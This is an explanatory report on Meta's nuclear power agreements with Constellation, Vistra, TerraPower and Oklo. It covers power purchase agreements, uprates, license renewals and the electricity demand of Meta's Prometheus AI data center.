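# Meta's nuclear power purchases, from the December 2024 request for proposals to the 6.6-gigawatt agreements of January 2026

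## How does a technology company buy nuclear power, and why does Meta want it?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is among the largest corporate buyers of nuclear power in the United States. Since June 2025 it has signed agreements with Constellation Energy and Vistra, which own operating nuclear plants, and with TerraPower and Oklo, which are developing reactors of new designs. Meta announced the Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo agreements together on 9 January 2026 and said they would support up to 6.6 gigawatts of capacity by 2035 (Meta, 2026). That total includes both existing plants and reactors that nobody has built yet.

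As recently as 2021, energy analysts were calling nuclear power a dying industry, according to a report on the deals by Latitude Media, an energy news outlet. Demand from the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers (here Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft), has changed that, and all four now have nuclear deals. They sign contracts with firms that run reactors, or hope to, without having to run one themselves. The contracts range from buying the output of a plant that has run for decades to funding the early development of one that may never open.

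### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a plant delivers electricity at a given moment; a megawatt-hour (MWh) is what one megawatt delivers in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at one moment. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant of 1 GW that never stopped would produce:

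1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

No plant runs at full power all the time, because reactors stop for refueling every 18 to 24 months and sometimes for repairs. A plant's capacity factor is the energy it produces in a year divided by what it would produce at full power all year. The US nuclear fleet's capacity factor was 93.0% in 2023, 90.8% in 2024 and 91.1% in 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's table *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. At the 2025 rate, a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces about 8.0 TWh a year. A gigawatt of wind turbines, at 33.8%, produces about 3.0 TWh, and a gigawatt of solar panels, at 24.0%, about 2.1 TWh.

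For a data center, the timing of power generation matters as much as the yearly total. In the same data, US solar panels ran at 31.9% of capacity in June 2025 and 13.1% in December. The nuclear fleet ran at 81.0% in October and 99.2% in December, because operators prefer to refuel in spring and autumn, when demand is low. Utilities use the term "firm power" for power that is available at any hour and in any weather. A single reactor provides firm power only between refueling stops, which last for weeks and leave its customers dependent on the rest of the grid.

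Companies often use units of capacity and energy interchangeably. Meta wrote in January of buying "more than 2.1 GW of energy" from two Ohio plants, but a gigawatt measures capacity. At the national capacity factor, 2.1 GW would produce about 17 TWh of energy a year.

### Buying from a shared grid

Technology companies usually buy nuclear power through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output on agreed terms.

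The plant sends its electricity onto the grid, where it mixes with the output of every other generator. In Ohio and Pennsylvania, the grid operator is PJM, which also runs the power market there and in all or part of eleven other states and Washington, DC. PJM continuously balances total supply and demand. The data center draws power from the grid through its local utility, as any large customer does. The physics of the network determines where electricity flows, so the reactor's output isn't routed specifically to the data center. The data center still has power when the contracted plant is down.

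Alongside these physical flows runs a separate flow of money. The buyer pays the generator the contract price and receives whatever the contract names, which may be any of three things:

- **Energy:** the megawatt-hours themselves, which the buyer can set against its own consumption or sell on.
- **Capacity:** in PJM's market, a generator's commitment to be available when the grid is short of power. The market prices this commitment separately from energy, so a plant earns money for being ready as well as for running.
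- **Clean-energy attributes:** certificates that a given megawatt-hour came from a carbon-free source, which the buyer can count in its emissions accounts.

Meta's contracts for Vistra's two Ohio plants cover both energy and capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*.

In one common form of PPA, the plant sells its power into the market, and the buyer and generator settle the difference between the market price and the contract price. Suppose the contract price is $80 per MWh. If the market price is $50, the buyer owes the generator $30, and if it is $100, the generator owes the buyer $20. The generator ends up with $80 either way, and the buyer is protected if prices rise. It is not public whether Meta's contracts settle this way, and CBS News reported that the parties disclosed no financial terms in January.

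A fixed income over 20 years can justify the owner of an old plant spending money on repairs, a longer license or larger turbines. Having a well-known customer also makes it easier for a developer with no plant to borrow. Meta says one purpose of its agreements with TerraPower and Oklo is to give the two companies "greater business certainty" and help them raise capital. Those agreements put money into projects well before they have any power to sell.

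The alternative is co-location, in which a company places its data center at the power plant and takes electricity directly, sometimes without using the public grid at all. Under Meta's January agreements, by contrast, Vistra's plants will keep delivering power to the PJM grid, and the new reactors are also meant to supply the grids that serve Meta's sites.

### Keeping a plant, enlarging it or building one

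A customer who wants more nuclear power than the market would otherwise supply can pay to keep an existing reactor open, to raise its output, or to build a new one. (A few owners are also reviving closed plants, as Constellation is doing for Microsoft, but Meta has no such deal.)

A reactor needs a license to stay open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, first licenses a power reactor for 40 years and can then extend the license by 20 years at a time. The second extension, called subsequent license renewal, covers years 60 to 80 of operation, according to the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*. To get it, the owner has to show how it will manage the aging of the plant's components. The Robinson plant in South Carolina received a 40-year license, a first renewal in 2004 and a second in April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *US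 plant cleared for extended operation in record time*. It may now run until July 2050.

Reviews of subsequent license renewals have become faster. *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they had taken about two and a half years on average, while *In quickest review, NRC approves 20-year renewal for Robinson* (Nuclear News, 2026) puts the typical time at 18 months. The magazine does not explain the difference. Robinson's review finished within 12 months, the quickest in the agency's history according to NRC (2026), and the two reactors at Hatch in Georgia were approved in June, also in under 12 months. A renewal adds no output, but it removes a deadline for closing. In 2025 the NRC renewed 13 reactor licenses covering 12,000 MW, or roughly an eighth of the country's nuclear capacity.

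An uprate is an increase in an existing reactor's licensed output. The license caps the heat the core may produce, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* explains how owners raise the cap. Typically the owner loads slightly more enriched fuel, or a larger share of fresh fuel, at a refueling. The core then makes more heat, the heat makes more steam, and the steam drives the turbine harder. Every pipe, pump, valve and transformer along the way has to cope with the extra flow. How much work this takes depends on the size of the increase:

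- **Under 2%:** better instruments measure the flow of water into the steam system more exactly. Less uncertainty about the reactor's true power lets the owner run closer to the limit.
- **About 2% to 7%:** the owner uses margin already in the design, mostly by changing instrument settings.
- **Up to 20%:** the owner usually has to replace or modify heavy equipment outside the reactor, such as high-pressure turbines, generators and transformers.

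The agency approved 171 uprates between the 1970s and January 2022, totaling about 8,000 MW of electric capacity, roughly as much as eight large reactors. Uprates are therefore common, but a large one still takes several years. The regulator's review is the shorter part. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, refers to a proposed 12-month limit for the largest category. Owners must also design and order the equipment, and they install most of it while the reactor is shut down for refueling. Meta expects the 433 MW of uprates at Vistra's three plants in the early 2030s, about five years or more after signing.

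New construction takes longest and goes wrong most often. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. Developers of smaller reactors hope to do much better by building parts in factories and repeating one design, but they have not yet done so in the United States. Oklo's first units for Meta may start as early as 2030 and TerraPower's as early as 2032, though both could start much later. In January 2026, Latitude Media called these timelines "aggressive, perhaps implausibly so". Neither company then held an NRC construction permit, although TerraPower's application for its first plant, in Wyoming, was in the last stage of review. Urvi Parekh, Meta's director of global energy, acknowledged that the schedule was "challenging".

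### Fast reactors and their fuel

TerraPower's Natrium and Oklo's Aurora are both sodium-cooled fast reactors, unlike any commercial reactor now running in the United States. When a uranium atom splits, it releases fast neutrons, which can split other atoms. In an ordinary reactor, the water that carries away the heat also slows these neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. A fast reactor is cooled by liquid sodium instead, which carries heat very well but slows the neutrons very little. Sodium also stays liquid up to about 880°C at normal pressure, so the reactor does not need the thick high-pressure vessel that hot water requires. However, sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so leaks are a serious hazard.

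A fast neutron is less likely than a slow one to split an atom, so fast reactors need fuel with more uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and today's US reactors use fuel enriched to at most about 5%. Natrium and Aurora need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. Enrichment companies have had little reason to make much HALEU because existing reactors don't use it. A developer of fast reactors therefore has to secure a fuel supply as well as a license and a site, which is one reason a customer's early money can matter.

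### What the power is for

Meta says it wants nuclear power because its AI work requires more electricity and nuclear plants supply it cleanly and at all hours. Meta names only one data center in the January announcement: Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, on the PJM grid. It announced Prometheus in July 2025 as a 1-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings, to open in 2026.

*Inside Prometheus*, by four Meta engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), reported on 19 October that the site's first phase was complete and that Meta had used it to train its Muse family of AI models. Two years earlier the site had been an ordinary data center handling web traffic. It now holds hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and Meta intends to reach about 1 million, working as one machine. A fault on a single computer can slow or stop a job running across all of them,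 so the owner of such a machine has reason to want electricity that does not depend on the weather.

Meta has not published the cluster's current power use, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images, regulatory filings and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated the power available to the computers, excluding cooling, at 76 MW in October 2025 and 471 MW at the end of August 2026, so the "1-gigawatt cluster" was a little under half built by then. It projected 676 MW for 30 November 2026 and 1,022 MW for the third quarter of 2028.

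Natural gas powers part of that growth. Epoch AI describes gas-fired plants beside the server buildings. One, Socrates South, was running about 139 MW of its 200 MW of turbines in late August. A second was due by the end of November, and a third, of up to 250 MW, is due in 2028. Prometheus should therefore reach its full size at least a year before the earliest date for any of the new reactors, and probably several years before the uprates are finished. Until then, the nuclear power Meta can count against the cluster's consumption comes from plants that were already running.

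Prometheus does not account for the size of the January agreements either. Running 1,022 MW of computers all year would take about 9 TWh, which a little over 1.1 GW of nuclear capacity could supply at the current capacity factor. Even with a generous allowance for cooling, Prometheus would need only a fraction of the 6.6 GW. Meta is buying for sites it has not yet built. On the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta's finance chief said the company had spent $31.1 billion on servers, data centers and networks that quarter, and Mark Zuckerberg pointed to another 1-gigawatt data center, planned with the investment firm BlackRock in El Paso, Texas.

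### Main dates

- **December 2024:** Meta issues a request for proposals (RFP), a public invitation to suppliers to submit offers, for 1 to 4 GW of new US nuclear capacity.
- **June 2025:** Meta signs its first nuclear agreement, with Constellation, for the existing plant at Clinton, Illinois.
- **January 2026:** Meta announces the agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo.
- **October 2026:** Meta reports that the first phase of Prometheus is complete.
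- **November 2026:** Epoch AI's projected date for 676 MW of computing power at Prometheus, with two gas plants in full operation.
- **December 2026:** The last month in which Meta can start buying from Vistra's Ohio plants on the timetable reported in January, which had purchases beginning later in 2026.

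## What did Meta ask for in December 2024, and what happened in the year after?

On 3 December 2024 Meta announced that it would ask nuclear developers for proposals to build 1 to 4 GW of new capacity in the United States, with deliveries to start in the early 2030s. The agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo followed thirteen months later. In the meantime Meta signed its first nuclear contract, with Constellation, for power from a reactor that has run at Clinton, Illinois, since 1987. That contract was separate from the request for proposals, and nearly all the capacity it covers already existed.

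### The site with the bees

The RFP was Meta's second attempt to get nuclear power (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). Meta had earlier been negotiating with the operator of an existing nuclear plant to supply a new AI data center. Then a rare species of bee was found on the land where Meta planned to build. Confino (2024), in *Meta’s plans to build a nuclear-powered data center for AI fell through*, relayed a Financial Times report that Mark Zuckerberg had told employees about the problem at a company meeting that autumn and said that Meta would otherwise have been the first major technology company with nuclear-powered AI.

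Computing's *Mark Zuckerberg nuclear project thwarted by bees* reports that the bees were one of several environmental and regulatory obstacles to the deal, and that Zuckerberg described it as on hold. Meta declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Confino names neither the plant nor its operator. The plan depended on one piece of land, while the RFP issued a month later was not tied to a particular site.

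### The terms of the request

The RFP is confidential. A developer who wanted to see it had to fill in a form and sign a non-disclosure agreement on Meta's template, and Meta then decided who qualified, according to Meta's *Nuclear Energy RFP Qualification Intake*. The form closed on 3 January 2025, and initial proposals were due on 7 February, as World Nuclear News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks up to 4 GW nuclear capacity* reported. Meta later wrote that the RFP had opened at the beginning of the year, so developers probably had about five weeks with the document. That is too little time to put a firm price on a new reactor, so Meta was presumably expecting outlines that it could negotiate from.

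The main terms are nonetheless public, because Meta set them out in its announcement and discussed them with reporters. Meta wanted 1 to 4 GW, roughly the capacity of one to four large conventional reactors. It would also consider small modular reactors (SMRs), which have capacities of up to about 300 MW and whose makers plan to build much of each unit in a factory. At that size, 4 GW would take thirteen or more units.

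Meta's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024) called for developers who would build several units to achieve "material cost reductions". The first reactor of a new design requires detailed engineering, a safety review of the design, and training for suppliers and crews, and later reactors can share those costs. If the shared costs come to $1 billion, a developer with four orders has to recover $250 million from each plant instead of the full amount from one. Crews also tend to work faster on the fourth copy than on the first. Each customer would rather buy the fourth copy, but this isn't a problem when one customer buys the whole series.

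Meta also wanted partners who would stay with a project from start to finish. In its announcement, Meta said they would "permit, design, engineer, finance, construct, and operate" the plants. Meta's Urvi Parekh added finding the land to that list in an interview for Axios' *Meta joins the nuclear-powered AI fray* (2024). On many nuclear projects, a utility, a reactor designer, a construction company and lenders divide this work, and they argue over who pays when the schedule slips. A partner who has to finance and run the plant as well as design it has a stronger reason to choose a design that can be built on time. But few companies can do all of it alone, and most developers of new designs have no operating record.

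Location mattered less to Meta than speed. Parekh told Axios that the company was "geographically agnostic", because the places where a developer could build fastest might not be near any particular data center. A Meta spokesperson said that the projects would support the company's whole portfolio of data centers, according to ESG Dive. In practice this meant that Meta would buy through the grid and could count power from a reactor in one state toward its consumption in another. The spokesperson said that Meta had no set number of partners and wanted companies that had experience with complex infrastructure and could deploy reactors safely and quickly.

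Camacho (2024), in *Meta joins Big Tech push for nuclear-powered data centers*, called Meta's open competition a novel method, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each negotiated with companies they had picked.

### Why Meta offered to pay early

Meta modeled its approach on its experience with renewable power. It began buying wind and solar power more than a decade ago, and by December 2024 it had contracts for over 12,000 MW worldwide. In a typical solar contract, the buyer pays only once the plant delivers power, and the developer borrows against the buyer's promise to pay. Parekh told Axios that renewable developers, like nuclear developers, had needed to know that there would be "someone to buy the electricity on the other side".

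A promise to pay on delivery helps a nuclear developer less. Meta said nuclear projects need more capital, take longer to develop, face more regulation and run for longer once built. The first two differences make each other worse because interest accumulates before the plant earns anything. At 8% a year, a dollar borrowed two years before the plant opens and makes its first sale grows to $1.17 by then, while one borrowed ten years before grows to $2.16. Regulation adds a different risk, because the developer has to spend heavily on engineering and site studies before it knows whether the regulator will approve the plant. Lenders avoid that stage because a rejected project leaves them with nothing to sell.

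A reactor's long operating life also complicates the contract, because a 20-year agreement covers only half of the first 40-year license. Whoever finances the plant is therefore betting on the price of electricity two decades after it opens.

Meta concluded that it would have to "engage nuclear energy projects earlier in their development lifecycle" than it had with solar and wind. Parekh said Meta was open to sharing costs early in development, in addition to buying the power later. She hoped this would overcome the industry's "hesitancy" to commit capital. Sharing costs also moves some of the risk to Meta, because money spent on permits and engineering is lost if the reactor never gets built.

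### More than 50 proposals and a shortlist

While considering the proposals, Meta joined Amazon, Google, the chemicals company Dow and others in pledging to support tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Nuclear Association's *Major Global Companies Pledge Historic Support to Triple Nuclear Energy* (2025) dates the pledge to 12 March 2025.

The only substantial account of the response to the RFP came on 3 June 2025, when Meta (2025) reported more than 50 qualified submissions from utilities, developers and nuclear technology manufacturers, proposing sites in more than 20 states. Meta had shortlisted projects in several states and was in final discussions about them, giving priority to sites where work could advance quickly and the timetable looked most certain. It did not name any bidder or say how many projects it had shortlisted. It also did not give the total capacity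 offered, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 1 to 4 GW the industry could supply by the early 2030s.

In December, Meta had aimed to add 1 to 4 GW of new capacity, but in June it described the RFP as "targeted at catalyzing early development activity for 1-4 gigawatts" of projects. Early development includes choosing a site, preparing permit applications and ordering the first equipment, and a project can go through all of it without a reactor ever being built. Meta did not comment on the change and may not have meant much by it, but the June wording better describes the agreements it later signed with TerraPower and Oklo.

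Meta wrote in June 2025 that it looked forward to finishing the process "this year". It announced the results on 9 January 2026, without explaining the delay. It wrote that the process had taught it how to better support nuclear projects during their development.

In June, Meta had hoped to invest in new reactors "across multiple grids and technologies", but both of the reactor developers it chose are working on sodium-cooled fast reactors, which differ in design and size. The RFP had also been open to large conventional reactors and small water-cooled ones, but Meta chose no developer of either.

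The other difference is that the agreement with Vistra mostly involves existing capacity. Meta's intake page had asked for "new nuclear energy resources", either SMRs or larger reactors, but Vistra's plants are decades old and only the 433 MW of planned uprates would be new. Meta nevertheless presented all three January agreements as results of the RFP, which is one reason their total of 6.6 GW could exceed the 4 GW at the top of the original range. Meta has not explained why it included existing plants, but a likely reason appears in its June announcement, which said people across the industry had told the company that such plants could not stay open indefinitely without partners to help pay for longer licenses and higher output. Meta had already acted on that advice at Clinton before the January agreements.

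### The Clinton agreement

On 3 June 2025 Constellation (2025) announced a 20-year power purchase agreement with Meta for Clinton, a single-reactor plant in central Illinois. The agreement is due to start in June 2027. Meta treated the deal as separate from the RFP, reporting on the two under different headings in the same announcement, and later called the deal its first nuclear agreement. The 6.6 GW total does not include it.

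Both companies gave the size of the deal as 1,121 MW, which includes the 30 MW of uprates they also mentioned. The plant's capacity before the uprates is 1,092 MW, according to Utility Dive (the figures are rounded). Constellation plans to first modify the high-pressure steam turbine, so that the plant turns steam into electricity more efficiently, and aims to finish that in 2027. The second step, measuring the reactor's power more exactly, is due in 2029. The plant should therefore reach 1,121 MW about two years after Meta's contract starts.

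Under its contract with Constellation, Meta buys only the clean-energy certificates from the Clinton plant, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA* explains. The agreement is virtual, so the plant still sells its electricity into the regional market, although Constellation described the contract as covering "the output" of the plant. Meta's later contracts for Vistra's Ohio plants are broader because they include energy and capacity.

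The certificates are useful to Meta because its policy is to match all its electricity use with clean energy, and that use is growing. At the national capacity factor, 1,121 MW would produce about 8.9 TWh a year, which would yield about 8.9 million certificates. Meta would need a little over 4 GW of solar panels to get as many.

A Constellation spokesperson told Utility Dive that the deal also needed no state or federal approval, partly because it does not redirect any power. Seven months earlier, federal regulators had rejected a plan to expand Amazon's supply from a neighboring nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The consultancy ClearView Energy Partners thought that Meta and Constellation had chosen a virtual contract, and presented it as a rescue, to avoid the backlash that co-location can provoke.

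Neither company disclosed the price. The investment bank Jefferies estimated the deal's value at around $70 per MWh, about $20 more than an Illinois plant could expect from selling energy and capacity from 2028. Jefferies thought the price might be higher, between $70 and the $80 to $88 that Constellation had quoted for future contracts. If the premium is $20 and applies to everything the plant produces, Meta will pay about $180 million a year above the market price, or $3.6 billion over the full term. Those totals are based on one bank's estimate from June 2025, and a change in market prices could alter them considerably.

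### The state support it replaces

Clinton's owner had planned to close the plant in 2017 after years of losses. Illinois kept it open by passing the Future Energy Jobs Act, which created zero emission credits. Electric utilities buy one credit for each eligible megawatt-hour of carbon-free power and recover the cost from their customers. Clinton and the two reactors at Quad Cities, another Illinois plant, won contracts to sell the credits. The program ends in May 2027, and Meta's agreement begins that June. Constellation says the agreement "essentially replaces" the credits.

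The credits were worth $16.50 each in the first year, according to NERA's *Public Notice of ZEC RFP Procurement Results* (2018). In the last year, from June 2026 to May 2027, they are worth $1.02. The fall is a result of the formula, which reduces the credit as market prices rise. The Illinois Power Agency (2026) calculated the final price as follows:

1. It starts from a figure for the damage done by carbon emissions, called the social cost of carbon, which is now $20.50 per MWh.
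2. It adds up expected prices for energy ($41.39) and capacity ($9.49), which come to $50.88.
3. It subtracts a fixed baseline of $31.40, leaving $19.48. This is the amount by which the market has improved for the plants.
4. It takes that amount off the social cost of carbon.

$20.50 − ($50.88 − $31.40) = $1.02

The state's target is about 20.1 million credits a year for the two plants together. These would cost $332 million at the first year's price, although a cap on customers' bills could delay part of the payment, and cost about $21 million at the current price. Meta stressed that its contract would keep Clinton running "without additional ratepayer support", but Illinois customers pay very little of that support now. If Jefferies is right about the $20 premium, Meta will pay roughly what the state would have paid per megawatt-hour if market prices had never risen above the baseline.

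### Would Clinton have closed without Meta?

The NRC renewed Clinton's license on 16 December 2025, which allows the plant to run until 2047. Constellation cautioned in *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Clinton & Dresden* (2025) that actual operation still depended on each plant's finances, and said that Meta's contract had settled the matter at Clinton. Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, for example, closed for economic reasons in 2019, and Constellation expects to spend $1.6 billion to reopen it for Microsoft. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, asked why anyone had let such a valuable plant close.

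The Clinton plant employs over 530 people directly and pays about $13.5 million a year in taxes. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated that closing it would add more than 34 million metric tons of carbon emissions over 20 years and cost the Illinois economy $765 million a year. Meta can claim credit for avoiding these effects only if the plant would otherwise have closed.

It looks doubtful that the Clinton plant's continued operation depended on Meta's contract. Constellation applied to renew the plant's license on 14 February 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Clinton Power Station, Unit 1; License Renewal* (2025). That was almost ten months before Meta announced its request for proposals and nearly sixteen months before the two companies announced their deal. An owner can apply for a license to keep its options open, so the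 date does not prove that Constellation would have run the plant without Meta. But it does show that the company thought another 20 years of operation worth preparing for without a contract from Meta.

Demand for power had also changed since 2017. Tremaine Phillips, a former member of Michigan's utility commission, told Utility Dive that "a deal would have been struck with someone, somewhere". Charles Hua, who runs the advocacy group PowerLines, thought "saved" might be a strong word. The credit formula supports their view, since by the state's measure the market now pays these plants $19.48 per MWh more than the baseline.

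Electricity prices could fall again before 2047, so a long contract is valuable to Constellation. How valuable depends on terms the companies have kept private. A guaranteed total price would protect Constellation if prices slump, while a fixed payment for each certificate would leave it with the risk on the electricity. Either way, Meta has made it more likely that Clinton will run for another two decades, though the plant was probably not about to shut without the deal.

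Meta later wrote that the agreement "helped extend the life" of the plant, which is fair. The clearest addition to the grid is the 30 MW of uprates, less than 3% of the plant's capacity.

A larger addition is possible at the same site. Constellation holds an early site permit for Clinton, which is the NRC's approval of a location for a new reactor before anyone has applied to build one. When it announced the Meta deal, the company said it was considering extending that permit or seeking a construction permit for an SMR or another advanced reactor. It was still evaluating both options in August 2025, according to Constellation's *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era* (2025). Meta's announcement says the agreement allows Constellation to explore such a project, but mentions no commitment by either company to build or pay for one.

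## What is Meta buying from Vistra's three existing plants?

Of the three companies in the January announcement, only Vistra owns reactors that already run. Meta is buying all the existing output of Vistra's two Ohio plants, Perry and Davis-Besse. It is also buying the output that Vistra plans to add through uprates at those two plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The power purchase agreements last 20 years and cover 2,609 MW, of which 2,176 MW exists today.

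Vistra is a Texas company that sells electricity to households and businesses and also runs gas, coal, solar and battery plants. It acquired the three nuclear plants in 2024, when it completed its purchase of Energy Harbor. A few years before that, an earlier owner had planned to shut them.

### What the contracts cover at each plant

The breakdown comes from Vistra's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the federal securities regulator on the day of the announcement.

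| Plant | Existing capacity (MW) | Existing capacity Meta is buying (MW) | Uprate Meta is buying (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | 1,268 | 1,268 | 213 |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | 908 | 908 | 80 |
| Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania | 1,872 | 0 | 140 |
| Total | 4,048 | 2,176 | 433 |

Meta is buying none of Beaver Valley's existing 1,872 MW, although both companies present the deal as support for three plants, of which Beaver Valley is the largest. Vistra will keep selling the present output of Beaver Valley's two reactors to other customers. In February 2026 Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said the company could still contract up to 3.2 GW at Beaver Valley and at Comanche Peak, its plant in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026). Comanche Peak has about 2,400 MW, of which Amazon has taken 1,200 MW, and Burke's figure includes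 about 200 MW of possible uprates there. The total reaches 3.2 GW only if all of Beaver Valley's existing output is still for sale.

At the national capacity factor, the 2,176 MW from the Ohio plants would produce about 17.4 TWh a year and the uprates another 3.5 TWh. Unlike the Clinton deal, the Vistra contracts include both energy and capacity, so they protect Meta against two prices that have been rising. PJM's capacity auction price for the year from June 2026 is about $329 per megawatt per day, up from $29 two years earlier. At that price, Perry's 1,268 MW is worth roughly $150 million a year, before PJM's deduction for expected outages. Companies that supply electricity in the region have to pay for capacity and pass on the cost, so a large customer that owns some can offset part of its bill.

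The uprates are harder to define as a product. An uprate has no meter of its own, so the contract needs a rule for deciding which of a plant's megawatt-hours come from it. At Perry and Davis-Besse the rule hardly matters, because Meta is buying all the output. At Beaver Valley, the 140 MW uprate will be about 7% of the enlarged plant's capacity. Meta might receive 7% of whatever the plant produces, or only the output above the old maximum. In the second case, if a small fault held the reactors slightly below full power, Meta would lose most of its share and the other customers would lose nothing. Vistra did not disclose the rule in its filing.

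### When the deliveries start

Burke gave the timetable on an earnings call on 26 February 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. MarketBeat, a financial news site, also reported the quarters for the uprates.

- **December 2026:** Perry's existing 1,268 MW.
- **December 2027:** Davis-Besse's existing 908 MW, which brings the total to 2,176 MW.
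- **Fourth quarter of 2031:** the 213 MW uprate at Perry, which brings the total to 2,389 MW.
- **2032 to 2034:** one more uprate each year, at Davis-Besse and the two Beaver Valley reactors, until the total reaches 2,609 MW by the fourth quarter of 2034.

Perry's deliveries are thus due to start this month. Vistra (2026) published its third-quarter results on 6 November, too early to report a start, and by 5 December neither company appeared to have announced one. The start would be hard to see from outside, because Perry has supplied the grid since the 1980s and will send it the same power under the contract. The contract changes who pays Vistra for that power and at what price.

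The companies have not explained why Meta starts buying from Davis-Besse a year later than from Perry. Vistra may already have sold Davis-Besse's 2027 power to another buyer, since generators usually sell much of their output a year or more ahead.

Nearly half of the new capacity is due in 2031, because Perry's uprate is the largest. If Vistra completed none of the uprates, Meta would still receive 83% of the contracted capacity.

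The 2,176 MW is the more certain part of the purchase because it comes from reactors that are already running, so Vistra needs to build nothing to begin deliveries. Meta has also contracted for 433 MW from uprates, which depend on work that has mostly not started. In its filing, Vistra warned investors that its ability to complete the uprates would be subject to "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances". It did not list the milestones or say which party could end the agreement if Vistra missed one.

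### How Vistra would get another 433 MW

Vistra (2026) describes the uprates as "equipment upgrades" and as the largest in the United States supported by a corporate customer. They would increase capacity by 17% at Perry, 9% at Davis-Besse, and an average of 7.5% across Beaver Valley's two reactors. Increases of that size usually require replacing heavy equipment outside the reactor.

The percentages don't translate exactly into the NRC's categories, which are based on the heat a reactor produces. Some of the gain may come from turbines that make more electricity from the same steam, as in the first step at Clinton. But a better turbine alone is unlikely to add 17%, so Perry will almost certainly need permission to run its reactor at higher power.

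A large uprate normally goes through these steps:

1. **Finding the limits.** Engineers model the plant at the higher power and identify the parts that lack margin. These may be pumps, the turbine, the generator, the transformers, or the condenser that turns used steam back into water.
2. **Redoing the safety analysis.** A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of fission keep decaying. This decay heat starts at around 6% or 7% of the power at which the reactor was running. If the power rises by 17%, so does the decay heat, and the owner has to show that the emergency cooling systems and the containment building can still cope.
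3. **Amending the license.** The license states the maximum heat output in megawatts, so the owner has to apply to the NRC to change it. The agency's staff check the new analysis, and members of the public can ask for a hearing.
4. **Ordering and installing equipment.** Turbines, generators and large transformers take years to arrive. The owner fits them during refueling stops, often over more than one stop because there is too much work for a few weeks.
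5. **Raising the power gradually.** Operators go up in stages and check for vibration, overheating and leaks at each one.

PJM must also confirm that the local network can carry the extra power. This is usually easier than connecting a new plant, because the power lines and substation are already there.

The details of an uprate vary with the type of reactor. Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley have pressurized water reactors, in which hot water from the core passes through steam generators and boils a separate supply of water. Perry has a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel and sends it straight to the turbine. Before leaving the vessel, the steam passes through a dryer, a large metal structure that removes droplets. Raising the power makes the steam flow faster, which can shake the dryer until the metal cracks. At Quad Cities in Illinois, part of a dryer broke in 2002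 within months of a large uprate. Engineers now analyze and monitor dryers much more carefully, but the risk of such damage is one reason operators must do more than install a new turbine before raising the power.

Vistra expects to spend on the uprates from 2026 through 2034, with less than 20% of the total spent by the end of 2028. Burke told investors that the focus on uprates would probably come after 2028. Vistra gave no dates in January for its uprate applications to the NRC. Vistra would probably have to apply by about 2029 to have Perry's extra capacity running in late 2031, since it would want the NRC's decision before shutting the plant to install the equipment.

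### Licenses that end before the contracts do

Twenty years of deliveries from Davis-Besse would run from December 2027 to December 2047. The plant's license ends in 2037, so Vistra still needs permission to produce about the last ten years of the power it has sold to Meta.

The four reactors' licenses expire at different times. Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) gives the current expiration dates, and a subsequent license renewal would add 20 years to each.

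| Reactor | Current license ends | With subsequent renewal | What Meta expects from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1 | 2036 | 2056 | Uprate between 2032 and 2034 |
| Davis-Besse | 2037 | 2057 | Existing output from December 2027, uprate between 2032 and 2034 |
| Perry | 2046 | 2066 | Existing output from December 2026, uprate in 2031 |
| Beaver Valley 2 | 2047 | 2067 | Uprate between 2032 and 2034 |

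Perry's current license covers almost exactly the 20 years that begin this month. The NRC granted the plant its first renewal in July 2025, six months before the Meta deal. Without it, the license would have expired in 2026.

At Beaver Valley 1, the existing license would expire two to four years after the uprate. That is too short a period to justify a new turbine, so Vistra will want to be confident of a renewal before it commits most of the money. The uprates may also need the longest license extensions. If each uprate has its own 20-year term from the date it starts, which neither company has confirmed, Meta would be taking power from Beaver Valley 1, which started up in 1976, until at least 2052.

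In January 2026 Vistra said it would "now begin planning for" subsequent renewals at all three plants, and in February Burke said the Meta contracts gave it the financial backing to apply and to run the sites into the 2050s and 2060s. Vistra does not appear to have filed an application since then. When the Energy Department announced its loan in October, it also said the investments would support the additional 20 years.

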